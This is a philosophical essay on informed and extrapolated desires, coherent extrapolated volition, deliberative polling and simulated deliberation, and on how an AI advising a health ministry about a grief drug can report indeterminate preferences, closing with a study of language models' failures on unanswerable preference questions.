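The philosopher David Enoch asked why theorists who think desires determine what is good for a person should prefer informed desires to actual ones. He compared this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Improving people's desires likewise seems to assume that there is already a right answer about what is good for them, which these theorists deny. Enoch exempted those who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that several leading theorists do.

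Sobel's main reply is that the facts a person needs to get right are about the options. Someone who misunderstands an option wants it as she imagines it, not as it is. A company trying to find out which ice cream someone likes best might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and change their order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows in advance which flavour she will prefer.

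This is a good reason to discount opposition to the grief drug from a man who thinks it erases memories. It is a weaker reason when nobody could fully know what the options are like. Sobel argued that no adviser could know what all of a person's possible first kisses would be like, because after the first she is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone. The grief drug raises the same difficulty. A fully informed adviser would know how a first bereavement feels both to someone who has never taken the drug and to someone who took it at twenty, but nobody can live through a first bereavement both ways.

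Sobel defends a theory of what is good for people, which may not be what they want. He adds that when people talk about what they "really want", they ordinarily mean their informed desires. That may be true of pineapple, but the widow could accept that the drug would be good for her and still not want it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. We would naturally say that Fred wants box B, although this describes a slightly different Fred, who knows where the diamond is. Yudkowsky then asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer from remote islands, would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might not recognise the man he would become.

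Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong as an extrapolation gets longer. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable, as when the widow's view in ten years depends on whom she happens to meet. *Muddle* means a person's wishes contradict each other. A man might resent the ministry equally whether or not it banned the grief drug. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. The man who is wrong about memory loss would change his mind after a short conversation, so the distance is short. The hospice chaplain might come to accept the drug only after years of work with people who have taken it. At the longest distances, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

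The essay proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also imagines that people had developed together, because they learn from one another. People can lose some of their current desires when they become more like the people they wish they were. For example, a man might support the grief drug because he is tired of listening to his sister mourn, and be ashamed of his impatience. The extrapolation would give that impatience less weight if he would disown it on reflection.

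The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if future people would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists.

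The proposal has rules for cases where people's wishes don't agree. If the result depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open. If the result is too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the failure is visible and safe. A model that only writes reports can follow the same rule more easily, by telling the ministry that people reach different answers after reflection and describing how those answers differ.

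According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and one of its main problems is that human values may not converge. A commenter in *CEV*, a forum discussion, argued that agreement becomes harder to find the further people's wishes are extrapolated, and suggested looking for agreement first and extrapolating afterwards. Looking for agreement first would preserve the near-universal objection to secretly giving patients the grief drug. But it would also set aside the question of whether to sell the drug, which people might have resolved by learning more.

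### Circular, indeterminate and passive

Even philosophers sympathetic to idealisation have worried that it is circular. Somebody has to choose the process of reflection, and the obvious person to do so is the one who will reflect. But the widow may be torn between a quiet month alone and a month of argument with other bereaved people. Asking which she would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help, because what counts as ideal reflection is what she is trying to decide.

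The approval of people who have been through a process isn't enough to show that it is a good one. A sect that taught its members to regard grief as a sin would probably also convince them that its teaching was the right way to learn about grief. The widow's current opinion of a process can't settle whether it is a good one either. If she learned that the month of argument would end with her no longer visiting her husband's grave, she might reasonably decide that the process was flawed.

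Reflection may also fail to produce a single answer. The widow could learn every fact about the drug and still not know how to weigh her loyalty against her sleep, and equally sensible ways of thinking it through might lead her to different answers. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* tries to exclude some of these by distinguishing valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of spinning pixels that hacks the brain. A harder case than the pixels would be a memoir by someone who took the drug, which contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers against grief. The widow may regard it as propaganda before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. Arbital's distinction depends on the standards she herself would endorse, but reading the book changes those standards.

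Idealisation can also seem too passive, because it treats the person's future verdict as something to discover and obey. Suppose a model correctly tells the widow that she would take the drug after a year of reflection. She can answer, without getting any fact wrong, that in that case she won't spend the year that way. She has used the prediction to decide what sort of person to become, which the prediction alone could not settle.

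One reply to the circularity is to proceed by small steps, each of which the person endorses before taking it. The widow could begin by catching up on sleep and reading the trial results, which hardly anyone would dispute, and then choose the next step in her improved condition. Nobody has to define the whole process in advance. (Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar chain when they leave the question of what people want to their future selves.)

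Small steps seem the best way to start, but supporters accept that they become less useful once people have fixed the obvious problems. A long series of steps can also lead someone to a result she would have hated at the start, even though she approved each step at the time. The widow as she was before reflecting could guard against this by reviewing the result, but then her uninformed self could veto anything she had learned, which is the problem reflection was meant to solve. And if she could have taken either of two series of steps and approved every step in both, her approval doesn't show which result to report.

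The difficulty is worse if a person has many ideal selves. The widow cares about her husband's memory, her children and her work. One fully informed and consistent version of her might put the children first and take the drug, while another might put loyalty first and campaign against it. Choosing the version closest to her present self would require a way to measure closeness, and would favour her uninformed starting point. The ideal selves could vote, but hardly anyone could work out the result or feel much reason to obey it.

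A more attractive solution is to let the actual person choose which of her ideal selves to trust, much as someone might appoint a trustee. The choice is hers and all the candidates are well informed, so this also answers the charge of passivity. But it settles what she wants only if there is one self she would choose. Its defenders accept this condition, which would fail if she tended to choose whichever self she met first. It also gives more guidance on how to decide than on what to report. A model can describe the candidates to the widow, but it can't choose for her and still report the answer as hers.

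### Three arguments, six orders

Suppose an undecided man will hear three arguments about whether to offer the grief drug. The argument from relief is that grief can ruin people's health and leave them unable to care for their children. The argument from experience is that people who have taken the drug still speak lovingly of their dead. The argument from loyalty is that the living owe it to the dead to grieve.

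In this invented case, the arguments have weights of +2, +1 and −2, but whichever he hears first counts double because it affects how he understands the others. If he has just accepted that grief is a form of loyalty, for example, he may take the contentment of people on the drug as a sign of what they have lost. He wants the drug offered if the total is above zero. Since the three weights add up to 1, the total is

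1 + (weight of the first argument)

| Order of the arguments | Total | Does he want the drug offered? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief, experience, loyalty | 3 | Yes |
| Relief, loyalty, experience | 3 | Yes |
| Experience, relief, loyalty | 2 | Yes |
| Experience, loyalty, relief | 2 | Yes |
| Loyalty, relief, experience | −1 | No |
| Loyalty, experience, relief | −1 | No |

He hears the same arguments in all six orders, and he says yes after four of them and no after two. Reporting that he would probably want the drug offered assumes that the six orders are equally likely. If the ministry always invites objectors to speak first, and they argue from loyalty, he will say no every time. Two-thirds is the share of orders that end in yes, not the chance that he secretly wants the drug offered.

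The figure of four yeses in six orders doesn't even describe him very well. A woman could give the arguments the same weights but count the last one double. She would also reach yes in four of the six orders, but her two noes would come when loyalty is last. She and the man would agree only in the two orders with loyalty in the middle.

With ice cream, the effect of order is plainly interference, like the effect of toothpaste. With arguments, it could be interference or part of how someone forms a view. The ministry could learn more by having the man hear the arguments again in a different order. If he eventually gives the same answer whichever order he started with, the order mattered only for a while, and the model can report that answer. If he doesn't, someone has to explain why one order is better than the others before calling its result his reflective preference.

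Until then, the model can give a conditional report, which is a want report that specifies the process under which it holds. For example, it might report, "After hearing these three arguments, he would want the drug offered unless he heard the one about loyalty first." This is as definite as the facts allow, and it shows the ministry that its choice of first speaker could determine the outcome.

Such reports have to be selective, because ten arguments can be presented in more than 3.6 million orders. A model would have to find out which differences in order affect the conclusion and report only those. A conclusion that holds in every order, as the objection to secret treatment presumably does, can be stated without conditions.

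### Letting people deliberate

Researchers can have people reflect on a subject and then survey them, rather than predict what they would think. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed deliberative polls for this purpose in the late 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a few days discussing the subject. Participants read briefing materials that aim to be balanced, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts from different sides and then retake the survey.

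In 2019 a project called America in One Room brought just over 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five subjects, including immigration and healthcare. A control group answered the same surveys without attending. Some opinions changed greatly. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40.

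The main criticism is that these changes may reflect the event as much as the arguments. A control group helps rule out the week's news as the cause, but it doesn't show whether people learned something, followed a persuasive speaker or moved towards what seemed acceptable among strangers. The organisers also choose the briefing materials and experts, and people who give up a weekend to discuss politics may differ from those who decline.

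The ministry could test part of this criticism by dividing 600 people into 60 groups of ten and randomly assigning ten groups to each of the six possible orders of the three arguments about the grief drug. Differences in the results would show how much the order matters, and if the results were similar, it would be easier to speak of a reflective preference. Either way, the poll would record what 600 people wanted after a weekend, while the rest of the public would still hold their earlier views.

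### Simulating the discussion

Deliberation is slow and expensive. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, estimated that a reasonably representative panel would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI systems face far too many questions about values for panels to answer them all. Leike proposes recording some real deliberations, training a language model on them and using it to simulate the rest.

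Developers would collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks about abortion. They would pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss the questions, with AI assistants to explain the facts and help look for compromises. Each participant would write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their opinions. The developers would train a model to read that description and imitate the participant's contributions. To answer a new question, they would give many copies of the model descriptions of different backgrounds, let them argue, and combine their conclusions by a vote or some other rule.

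Leike imagines a button in ChatGPT that lets a user object to an answer and starts a simulated panel. The user could read the whole discussion or join in. Developers could also repeat a discussion with different participants to see whether the result changed. The ministry could likewise simulate panels hearing the arguments about the grief drug in all six orders, hundreds of times, which no real panel could do. But simulated people can respond to an experiment several times as strongly as real people, so the simulation might exaggerate the effect of order.

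The best test, according to Leike, would compare the decisions of simulated panels with those of real ones. It is also the most expensive, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for this proposal. Leike cites an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, as a first step. In it, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a DeepMind model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Like the Habermas Machine, one version drafted statements and predicted which ones people would prefer, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises* explains. It didn't simulate a discussion in which people might change their minds.

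Leike considers that kind of change technically difficult to simulate. It is also hard to make simulated people better informed and more thoughtful without changing their values, since education often changes real people's values. Leike describes the proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but intends it to represent humanity's current values. When people's moral views change, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model. A simulated panel might therefore show what people would conclude after a weekend's discussion, but it isn't meant to anticipate changes in the public's moral views.

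Leike acknowledges a legitimacy problem, because most people wouldn't take part in the process or understand the technology behind it. If a decision turned out badly, there would be no person to hold responsible. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes the more general objection that democratic institutions are valuable for their own sake as well as for their results, and that language models cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle. Critics of simulated deliberation have compared it to sending a robot to the gym to lift weights for you.

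The objection is decisive against replacing public deliberation with simulation, but Leike doesn't propose that, and he thinks important decisions should always involve people. The objection is weaker against using a simulation as evidence, since a forecast of a debate can be accurate even if the debate never happens. But predicting that people would come to hold a view doesn't mean they hold it now. If arguing with the chaplain would lead the widow to accept the drug, but they never argue, she still doesn't accept it. The ministry couldn't defend a law to her by citing concessions that only her simulation had made.

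Other projects use language models to help real people deliberate. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes pilot experiments with Claude on Polis, a platform for large public discussions, which found that Claude could help people run these discussions more efficiently. Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine also relies on real participants. These methods take more of participants' time than a simulation would, but the resulting views belong to people who have actually considered the question.

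### When current and reflective preferences conflict

In the invented findings given earlier, 44 per cent of people would vote for the grief drug now, but 70 per cent would allow it, with a waiting period, after a year of reflection. A model that reported only one of these figures would leave out either what people think now or that they would probably change their minds. Reporting both takes one extra sentence, but the model still has to put one figure first, and a busy minister may read only that one.

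An AI that leads with what people would want after reflection could be accused of paternalism. A minister could likewise overrule most voters and claim to be giving them what they really want. Yudkowsky saw this danger. He thinks that in ordinary life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives. If the friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", others should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following the friend's deeper wishes while the friend protests.

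Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligent AI, which might extrapolate much better than people can. But when a model advises a ministry, politicians still decide whether to overrule the public, and better predictions would make it easier for them to do that with a clear conscience.

An AI that leads with people's current preference can instead be accused of complacency. Arbital gives the example of Ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence what to aim for, and suggests that they would have included a glorious death in battle. People's present views of the grief drug may look just as odd to their grandchildren. Some of the opposition in the referendum would come from people who think the drug erases memories, and a report that led with the 44 per cent could make their mistake look like a considered judgement.

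How much reflection a change of mind would take helps to decide between the two. If people would change their minds after a short explanation, the ministry can give them the explanation and ask again instead of acting on a prediction. If they would change their minds only after a year of reflection, the AI should report their current preference first, because it is the only one they hold and could confirm if asked. The AI can then give the longer forecast and the process it assumes.

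Predicted regret deserves more prominence. Suppose the figures were reversed, so that a majority wanted free sale of the drug now but would oppose it after a year. A minister should hear about the predicted opposition before the latest poll result, because nobody who has taken the drug can get their grief back. Yudkowsky's preference for listening more readily to "no" than to "yes" seems right here, since a mistaken warning would delay the drug by only a year. That delay would still be hard on people who are grieving now, so the model should also report how many of them want the drug at once.

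## How to say that nothing settles the answer

In the example of the three arguments, a man's view of the grief drug depends on which argument he hears first. If nothing makes one order better than another, no fact settles what he would want after reflection. In that case, a model misleads the health ministry by saying "I don't know what he would want", because the ministry will assume there is an answer that more research could find.

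### Nothing left to find out

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, imagines someone who can see a glass just well enough to tell that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If a friend who can't see the glass asks whether it is at least 65 per cent full, "I don't know" is the right reply. If the friend asks whether it is "pretty full", the same reply would wrongly suggest that the speaker can't see it properly, when in fact ordinary usage doesn't settle whether such a glass is pretty full. Dorr thinks the speaker would do better to say that it is about two-thirds full, or that it is a borderline case.

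This suggests a test for reports of what someone wants. Suppose the model had every relevant fact about a person, including every answer he would give, every choice he would make and everything he cares about. If those facts would settle what he wants, the model is only missing information; otherwise, what he wants is indeterminate. The test applies to one meaning of "want" at a time, since what he would tell a pollster today may be definite even if nothing settles what he would want after reflection.

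Some philosophers deny that anything is indeterminate in this sense. Timothy Williamson holds that there is always a fact about whether someone is rich, even if nobody could ever discover it. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds this "beyond belief" and argues that it blurs a distinction science needs, between facts nobody can discover and cases where there is no fact. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Some details of the inside of a black hole may be impossible to discover, yet they are facts. It is hard to believe that there is a similarly hidden fact about what a man wants when he has divided feelings about a drug.

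### Why 50 per cent is misleading

A model that expresses indeterminacy as a probability of 50 per cent can mislead the ministry. If the ministry hears that there is a 50 per cent chance that the man wants the drug offered, it will expect the answer to be yes in about half of such cases. It may then pay for a study to find out, or weigh the costs and benefits by the odds. But when nothing settles the answer, no study can find it, and it is unclear what the 50 per cent would refer to.

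Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses an example to show the problem with giving odds. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. He can spend his money on a few last parties or invest it so that Omega becomes rich.

Suppose first that the machine works by chance. Half the time Alpha comes out unharmed, and half the time it destroys him and Omega is somebody else. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

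| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is somebody else | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Don't invest | +10 | −90 | −40 |

Alpha should invest, because 0 is better than −40. Suppose instead that the machine always changes Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is still him. The four values can stay the same, but Alpha no longer has any odds to average them with, and if he used 50 per cent he would be making that number up.

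A ministry given a figure of 50 per cent for the grief drug could make the same calculation without realising that the odds were invented. To avoid this, the model should keep its own uncertainty separate from the lack of a settled answer. For example, it could say it is 90 per cent sure that nothing settles what the man wants, which is an ordinary probability that his values leave the question open.

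A theory by Nicholas Smith, discussed in Keefe's *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017), could justify answering 50 per cent. Smith thinks that claims can be true to a degree and that a person's confidence in a claim should equal the degree of truth they expect it to have. Someone who is certain that a claim is exactly half true should then be 50 per cent confident in it, but so should someone who thinks it is either completely true or completely false and has no idea which. Even if Smith is right, the ministry can't tell from the number alone which of these two cases the model's answer reflects.

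### Reporting what every weighting supports

Economists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1962 Robert Aumann questioned whether real people's preferences are complete and whether rationality requires them to be, and he developed a theory of utility that does not require completeness.

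A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that the difference depends on the person's preferences, not on whether the things compared are alike. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Another shopper may have no preference between the same bundles because her preferences don't cover that comparison.

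One way to represent such gaps is to give a person several utility functions instead of one. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) covers preferences between lotteries. These preferences may be incomplete but must satisfy the other standard axioms. The paper proves that, under a technical condition on the possible prizes, a set of utility functions can represent them, and that this set is unique in a well-defined sense.

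A model can use such a set, U, to decide what to report. It may say that a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) for every u in U

This rule requires unanimity among different ways of weighing one person's values. U contains the admissible functions, meaning those that fit everything settled about what the person wants. If these functions rank x and y differently, the model should report that nothing settles which of the two the person prefers.

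Take an undecided widower and, for this invented example, suppose that only two things matter to him. He wants relief from his pain, and he wants to go on missing his wife. Offering the full drug scores +6 for relief and −4 for missing her. If w is the weight he gives to relief and 1 − w the weight he gives to missing her, its value to him, compared with no drug at all, is

6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4

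His clear judgements limit w. He would accept a treatment that scored +7 for relief and −3 for missing her, so 7w − 3(1 − w) can't be negative, and w must be at least 0.3. He would refuse one that scored +3 and −7, so w can be at most 0.7. Nothing else he thinks, says or does narrows the range.

The value of the full drug is therefore anywhere from −1 to 3. It changes sign at w = 0.4, so the drug is worth offering under some admissible weights but not others. This makes it indeterminate whether he wants it offered.

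Now suppose the company also makes a weaker dose, which scores +3 for relief and only −1 for missing her. Its value is

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

This runs from 0.2 to 1.8 and is positive for every admissible weight, so the model can report without hedging that he would rather have the weaker dose offered than no drug. But it can't report that he prefers the weaker dose to the full drug, because the full drug has the higher value if w is above 0.5 and the lower value if below.

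An analyst who picked the middle of the range to get a single answer might make claims that the range doesn't support. At w = 0.5, the full drug and the weaker dose are both worth exactly 1, so the analyst would report that the widower wants either of them offered and is indifferent between the two. Only the claim that he wants the weaker dose offered would be justified. If he were indifferent, adding a bonus worth 0.1 to him, such as free counselling, to the full drug would make him prefer it. On the actual range it wouldn't, because the full drug with the bonus could still be worth over a point more or less than the weaker dose.

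Three-quarters of the range lies above 0.4, but this doesn't show that he mostly wants the full drug, because that share depends on how the analyst measures the weights. If the analyst instead uses the ratio of relief to missing her, w/(1 − w), the range runs from 3/7 to 7/3 and the change of sign comes at 2/3. Seven-eighths of the range then favours the drug, though nothing about the widower has changed. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams, 2010) explores a theory in which claims can be determinate to a degree. To report such a degree here, a model would first need a reason to prefer one scale.

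The model can apply the rule to each person in a population and count the people in each of three groups. Suppose that 45 per cent definitely want the full drug offered, 25 per cent definitely don't, and nothing settles what the other 30 per cent want. The share who want it is then anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent, depending on how one weighs the last group's values. So nothing settles whether most people want it, even given every fact about them. If the first group were 55 per cent, the model could report that most people want it, even if nothing settled what everyone else wanted.

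### Logic for unsettled claims

Logicians have developed similar tools for claims in general. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, a claim can be true, false or indeterminate. An "or" sentence is true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise indeterminate.

Supervaluation works more like the unanimity rule. It counts a vague claim as determinately true if the claim is true on every admissible way of making it precise. Each admissible value of w is one way of making "he wants the drug offered" precise.

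The two approaches can disagree, as they do about the claim that the widower either wants the full drug offered or prefers the weaker dose to it. The first part is true if w is above 0.4 and the second if w is below 0.5, so every admissible weight makes at least one of them true. The claim is therefore determinately true under supervaluation. In Kleene's logic it is indeterminate, because both parts are. Supervaluation seems more useful here because it preserves a connection the ministry might want to know about between the two options.

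But a true sentence of this kind can still mislead. Dorr thinks it is strictly true that a paint chip on the border between red and orange "is either red or orange", but that people avoid saying so because it invites the question "Which is it?", which has no straightforward answer. "People either want the drug or they don't" has the same problem. A model would do better to say that the widower would still prefer the weaker dose to the full drug if he doesn't want the full drug.

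### How confident an honest model should be

If an honest model reports its beliefs, what it should say about an indeterminate claim depends on what it should believe about it. Philosophers disagree about what to believe in such cases, and their theories lead to different reports.

Field argues that someone can have little confidence both in a claim and in its opposite. To calculate confidence in a claim A, he uses the probability that A is determinately true:

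confidence in A = P(A is determinately true)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20 per cent to the widower determinately wanting the full drug offered, 10 per cent to him determinately not wanting it, and 70 per cent to nothing settling the matter. Its confidence is then 0.2 in "he wants it" and 0.1 in "he doesn't". These add up to 0.3, and the missing 0.7 is the probability it gives to the question being indeterminate. A model that was merely ignorant might have confidences of 0.5 in each, which add up to 1.

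On this view, a model should never report only one number. If the ministry heard only "20 per cent", it would conclude that the widower probably opposes the drug. It also needs to know the model's confidence in "no", or simply that the question probably has no answer.

Dorr holds that if a claim is indeterminate, it can also be indeterminate whether someone believes or knows it. If you ask the person looking at the glass whether she thinks it's pretty full, she might sensibly say "I do and I don't". So on Dorr's view, a model that knew all about the widower wouldn't determinately fail to know whether he wants the drug offered. Field holds that nobody can know a claim that isn't determinate, so on that view the model could truthfully say "I don't know", although this would leave out the reason.

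Dorr's main argument is that absurd consequences follow from the view that nobody can ever know an indeterminate claim. If the law of the excluded middle holds, the glass either is or isn't pretty full, and anyone who holds this view has to say that nobody can ever find out which. That sounds as strange as Williamson's view. Field would presumably reply that speculating about which it is makes no sense, and his theory of confidence is meant to explain why. He too accepts the excluded middle, so in his theory someone can be certain that the glass either is or isn't pretty full without having any confidence in either possibility.

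Williams starts from what people should do. If Alpha has to decide whether to invest, he can't do something in between. On Williams's theory, Alpha may settle the question arbitrarily, even at random, but must then stick to that answer in later choices. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams extends this to choices between conflicting values, such as the widower's. Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to the theory and argues that what it is rational to do now never depends in itself on what one thought or did earlier.

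If the ministry's form had only two boxes, Williams's theory would allow a model to tick either. That might be reasonable for one person making one decision, but it is much less so for a model that answers thousands of people. Copies of the model could give opposite answers to the same question, and each would seem to report what the widower wants. If all the copies gave the same arbitrary answer, they would be making the choice for everyone who asked. A model that can write a full sentence can avoid both problems by saying that nothing settles the answer and leaving the choice to the widower.

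The dispute is far from over. In *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, Santorio and Williams show that a plausible principle about certainty leads to a puzzle when applied to indeterminate claims. A model can write its report without a solution, because Field, Dorr and Williams all reject presenting a plain yes as a fact, and a description of what the widower's values support is accurate on all three views.

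The best-guess definition of honesty from Friedl and colleagues needs to allow "nothing settles it" as an answer. If the only possible answers are yes and no, a model with the beliefs above would have to say yes, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. Once the third answer is allowed, the same definition requires the model to give it.

### Where the range ends

The example assumes that weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are admissible and that 0.29 isn't. Nobody's values have such exact limits. The widower may be unsure whether he would accept the treatment that set the lower limit, and there may be no fact about that either.

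Field raises a related problem for supervaluation. If "admissible" means "not determinately wrong", using it to explain "determinate" is circular. He thinks people may have to understand determinacy through its role in their thinking, much as they understand "not" without being able to define it in simpler terms. He also allows that some people may be neither determinately rich, nor determinately not rich, nor determinately borderline.

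This is less of a problem for a report because the model can say how far its conclusion depends on the limits. The weaker dose has a positive value whenever w is above 0.25, so the model can say that the widower wants it offered unless relief counts for less than a third as much to him as missing his wife. That holds whether the lower limit is 0.28 or 0.33. The exact limit matters more for the full drug. If it could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, the model should say it is unclear whether his values leave the question open or settle it in favour of the drug.

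An analyst can still abuse this approach by choosing the range of weights that produces a preferred answer. If every weight below 0.4 is excluded, the person counts as wanting the full drug, and if weights down to 0.2 are admitted, it is indeterminate whether the person wants even the weaker dose. So a model should report which of the person's judgements set the limits of the range. The ministry can then ask about those judgements again in different words and see whether the answers change.

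### An excuse for saying nothing

A minister could object that the model is avoiding the question. The ministry has to decide whether to allow the drug, and being told that nothing settles what people want doesn't help. Philosophers who say that morality is sometimes indeterminate face the same complaint. Bales (2017) asks what guidance people can take from the claim that it is indeterminate whether an action is permissible, and gives a counterexample to two existing answers. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) surveys the kinds of moral guidance a theory could still give someone when it is indeterminate what they ought to do.

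A want report does less than a moral theory and doesn't have to recommend anything. For the widower, a model could write: "He wants the weaker dose offered. He wants the full drug offered if relief counts for more than two-thirds as much to him as missing his wife, and nothing about him settles whether it does." The ministry learns that the weaker dose is acceptable by his standards and exactly which judgement the full drug depends on. If it allows the full drug, it will know that it has made that judgement itself.

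It should also be harder for a model to claim that a question is indeterminate than to say that it doesn't know. The model should have to produce two admissible weightings that give opposite answers and explain why nothing about the widower rules out either. For the full drug, it could give w = 0.35, which makes the value −0.5, and w = 0.6, which makes it 2. If it can't meet this requirement, it may not have looked hard enough, and "I don't know" would be the honest reply. Developers also have to avoid rewarding a model for abstaining when it could have answered.

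### What models do with incomplete preferences

So far, language models seem to have the opposite fault. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B lists of people's preferences and asked questions about them. They asked each model each type of question 30 times. Only some of the questions had answers that followed from the lists.

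The simplest questions asked for one fact, such as where a person ranked an item. That question has no answer if the person's list leaves out the item. Others asked the model to compare items, or to count how many people preferred one item to another. When a question had no answer, a model had to say so to score a point. All the models did much worse on these questions than on matching questions with answers, and in several settings they scored close to zero. The gap was smallest when the model only had to notice that an item was missing from a list. It was largest for comparisons, where nothing was visibly missing and the model had to work out that the information given didn't settle the answer.

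The clearest failures involved bundles. Suppose a bereaved woman ranks four kinds of help: a night nurse first, then counselling, then a memorial garden, then a support group. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have the nurse and the support group or counselling and the garden, because the first bundle contains both her favourite and her least favourite. On nearly every pair of this sort, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones match. The models followed it even when one bundle contained a single item and the other contained 20.

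Some people may choose this way, but nothing in the lists showed that these people did. The models' answers rarely included a note that they relied on an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues marked answers wrong even with such a note, which seems strict, but they found essentially the same gap when they marked those answers right. For the widower, the rule would give all the weight to whichever value he ranked first. If that were relief, w would be 1, which his clear judgements rule out.

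The models made different mistakes when the researchers gave them separate comparisons instead of a ranking. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, it follows that she prefers a to c, but often no such chain connects two items. In those cases Claude and Gemini tended to pick one anyway, for example by counting how many other items each had beaten, or to say that the question was badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped looking for a chain too early and said that no answer followed, so they did well when there was no chain and badly when there was one.

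Telling the models that a question might have no answer helped somewhat. Hosseini and colleagues tried adding "if known" to the question and offering a list of answers that included "there is not enough information to decide". The list helped more, though not on every task. In the test with separate comparisons, it made Gemini better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it led Claude to say there was not enough information even when the answer followed from the comparisons. Giving examples, or telling the models not to make assumptions, didn't work reliably either.

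Letting the models write and run programs eliminated the mistakes caused by long lists, as long as the questions had answers. But the models got every question wrong when the ranking couldn't compare the bundles, because they wrote the lexicographic rule into the program. A ministry might well trust such a result more because it came from a program.

### When no outcome meets the requirement

Hosseini and colleagues also tested problems in which the preferences were fully specified but a solution might not exist, just as no option beats all the others in a voting cycle. One task was to match people in one group with partners from another so that no two people who weren't matched with each other would both be at least as happy together as with their assigned partners. Such a matching may not exist if people rank some partners equally.

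GPT-5.2 recognised most of the impossible problems when they had ten participants, probably because it could check nearly every arrangement. With 30 participants, it did no better than the other models. When the researchers let the models reply that no solution existed, the models recognised more of the impossible problems but also began to call solvable ones impossible. The models also often chose wrong answers from a list of proposed solutions, which should have been easier because they only had to check each one, and they picked "none of the above" too rarely when it was correct.

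Writing code improved performance on impossible problems, because the models often included a check for whether a solution existed, but it didn't help with incomplete preferences. Changing the question produced roughly the reverse pattern. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of failure have different causes. If they are right, a developer who fixes one can't assume the other is fixed.

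### How far the results apply

None of these tests required a model to distinguish an unknown answer from one that doesn't exist. The woman with the four kinds of help may know which bundle she wants even though the ranking doesn't show it, in which case her preference is unknown. If she has no preference between the bundles, it may be indeterminate. "The list doesn't settle it" is the correct reply in both cases. A model that can't give that reply is unlikely to identify which case applies, but a model that can give it still needs to identify the case.

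The study also has limits. Newer models may do better. The researchers generated the preferences at random and gave them to the models as lists, mostly in a machine-readable format. Results were similar when they wrote the preferences in ordinary language. But the models never had to infer a real person's preferences from an interview, where hesitations and second thoughts might make a gap easier to notice.

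Research on other subjects suggests the problem isn't limited to ranked lists. Hosseini and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues. It found that leading models still couldn't reliably decline to answer when they should, and that training models to reason can make this worse.

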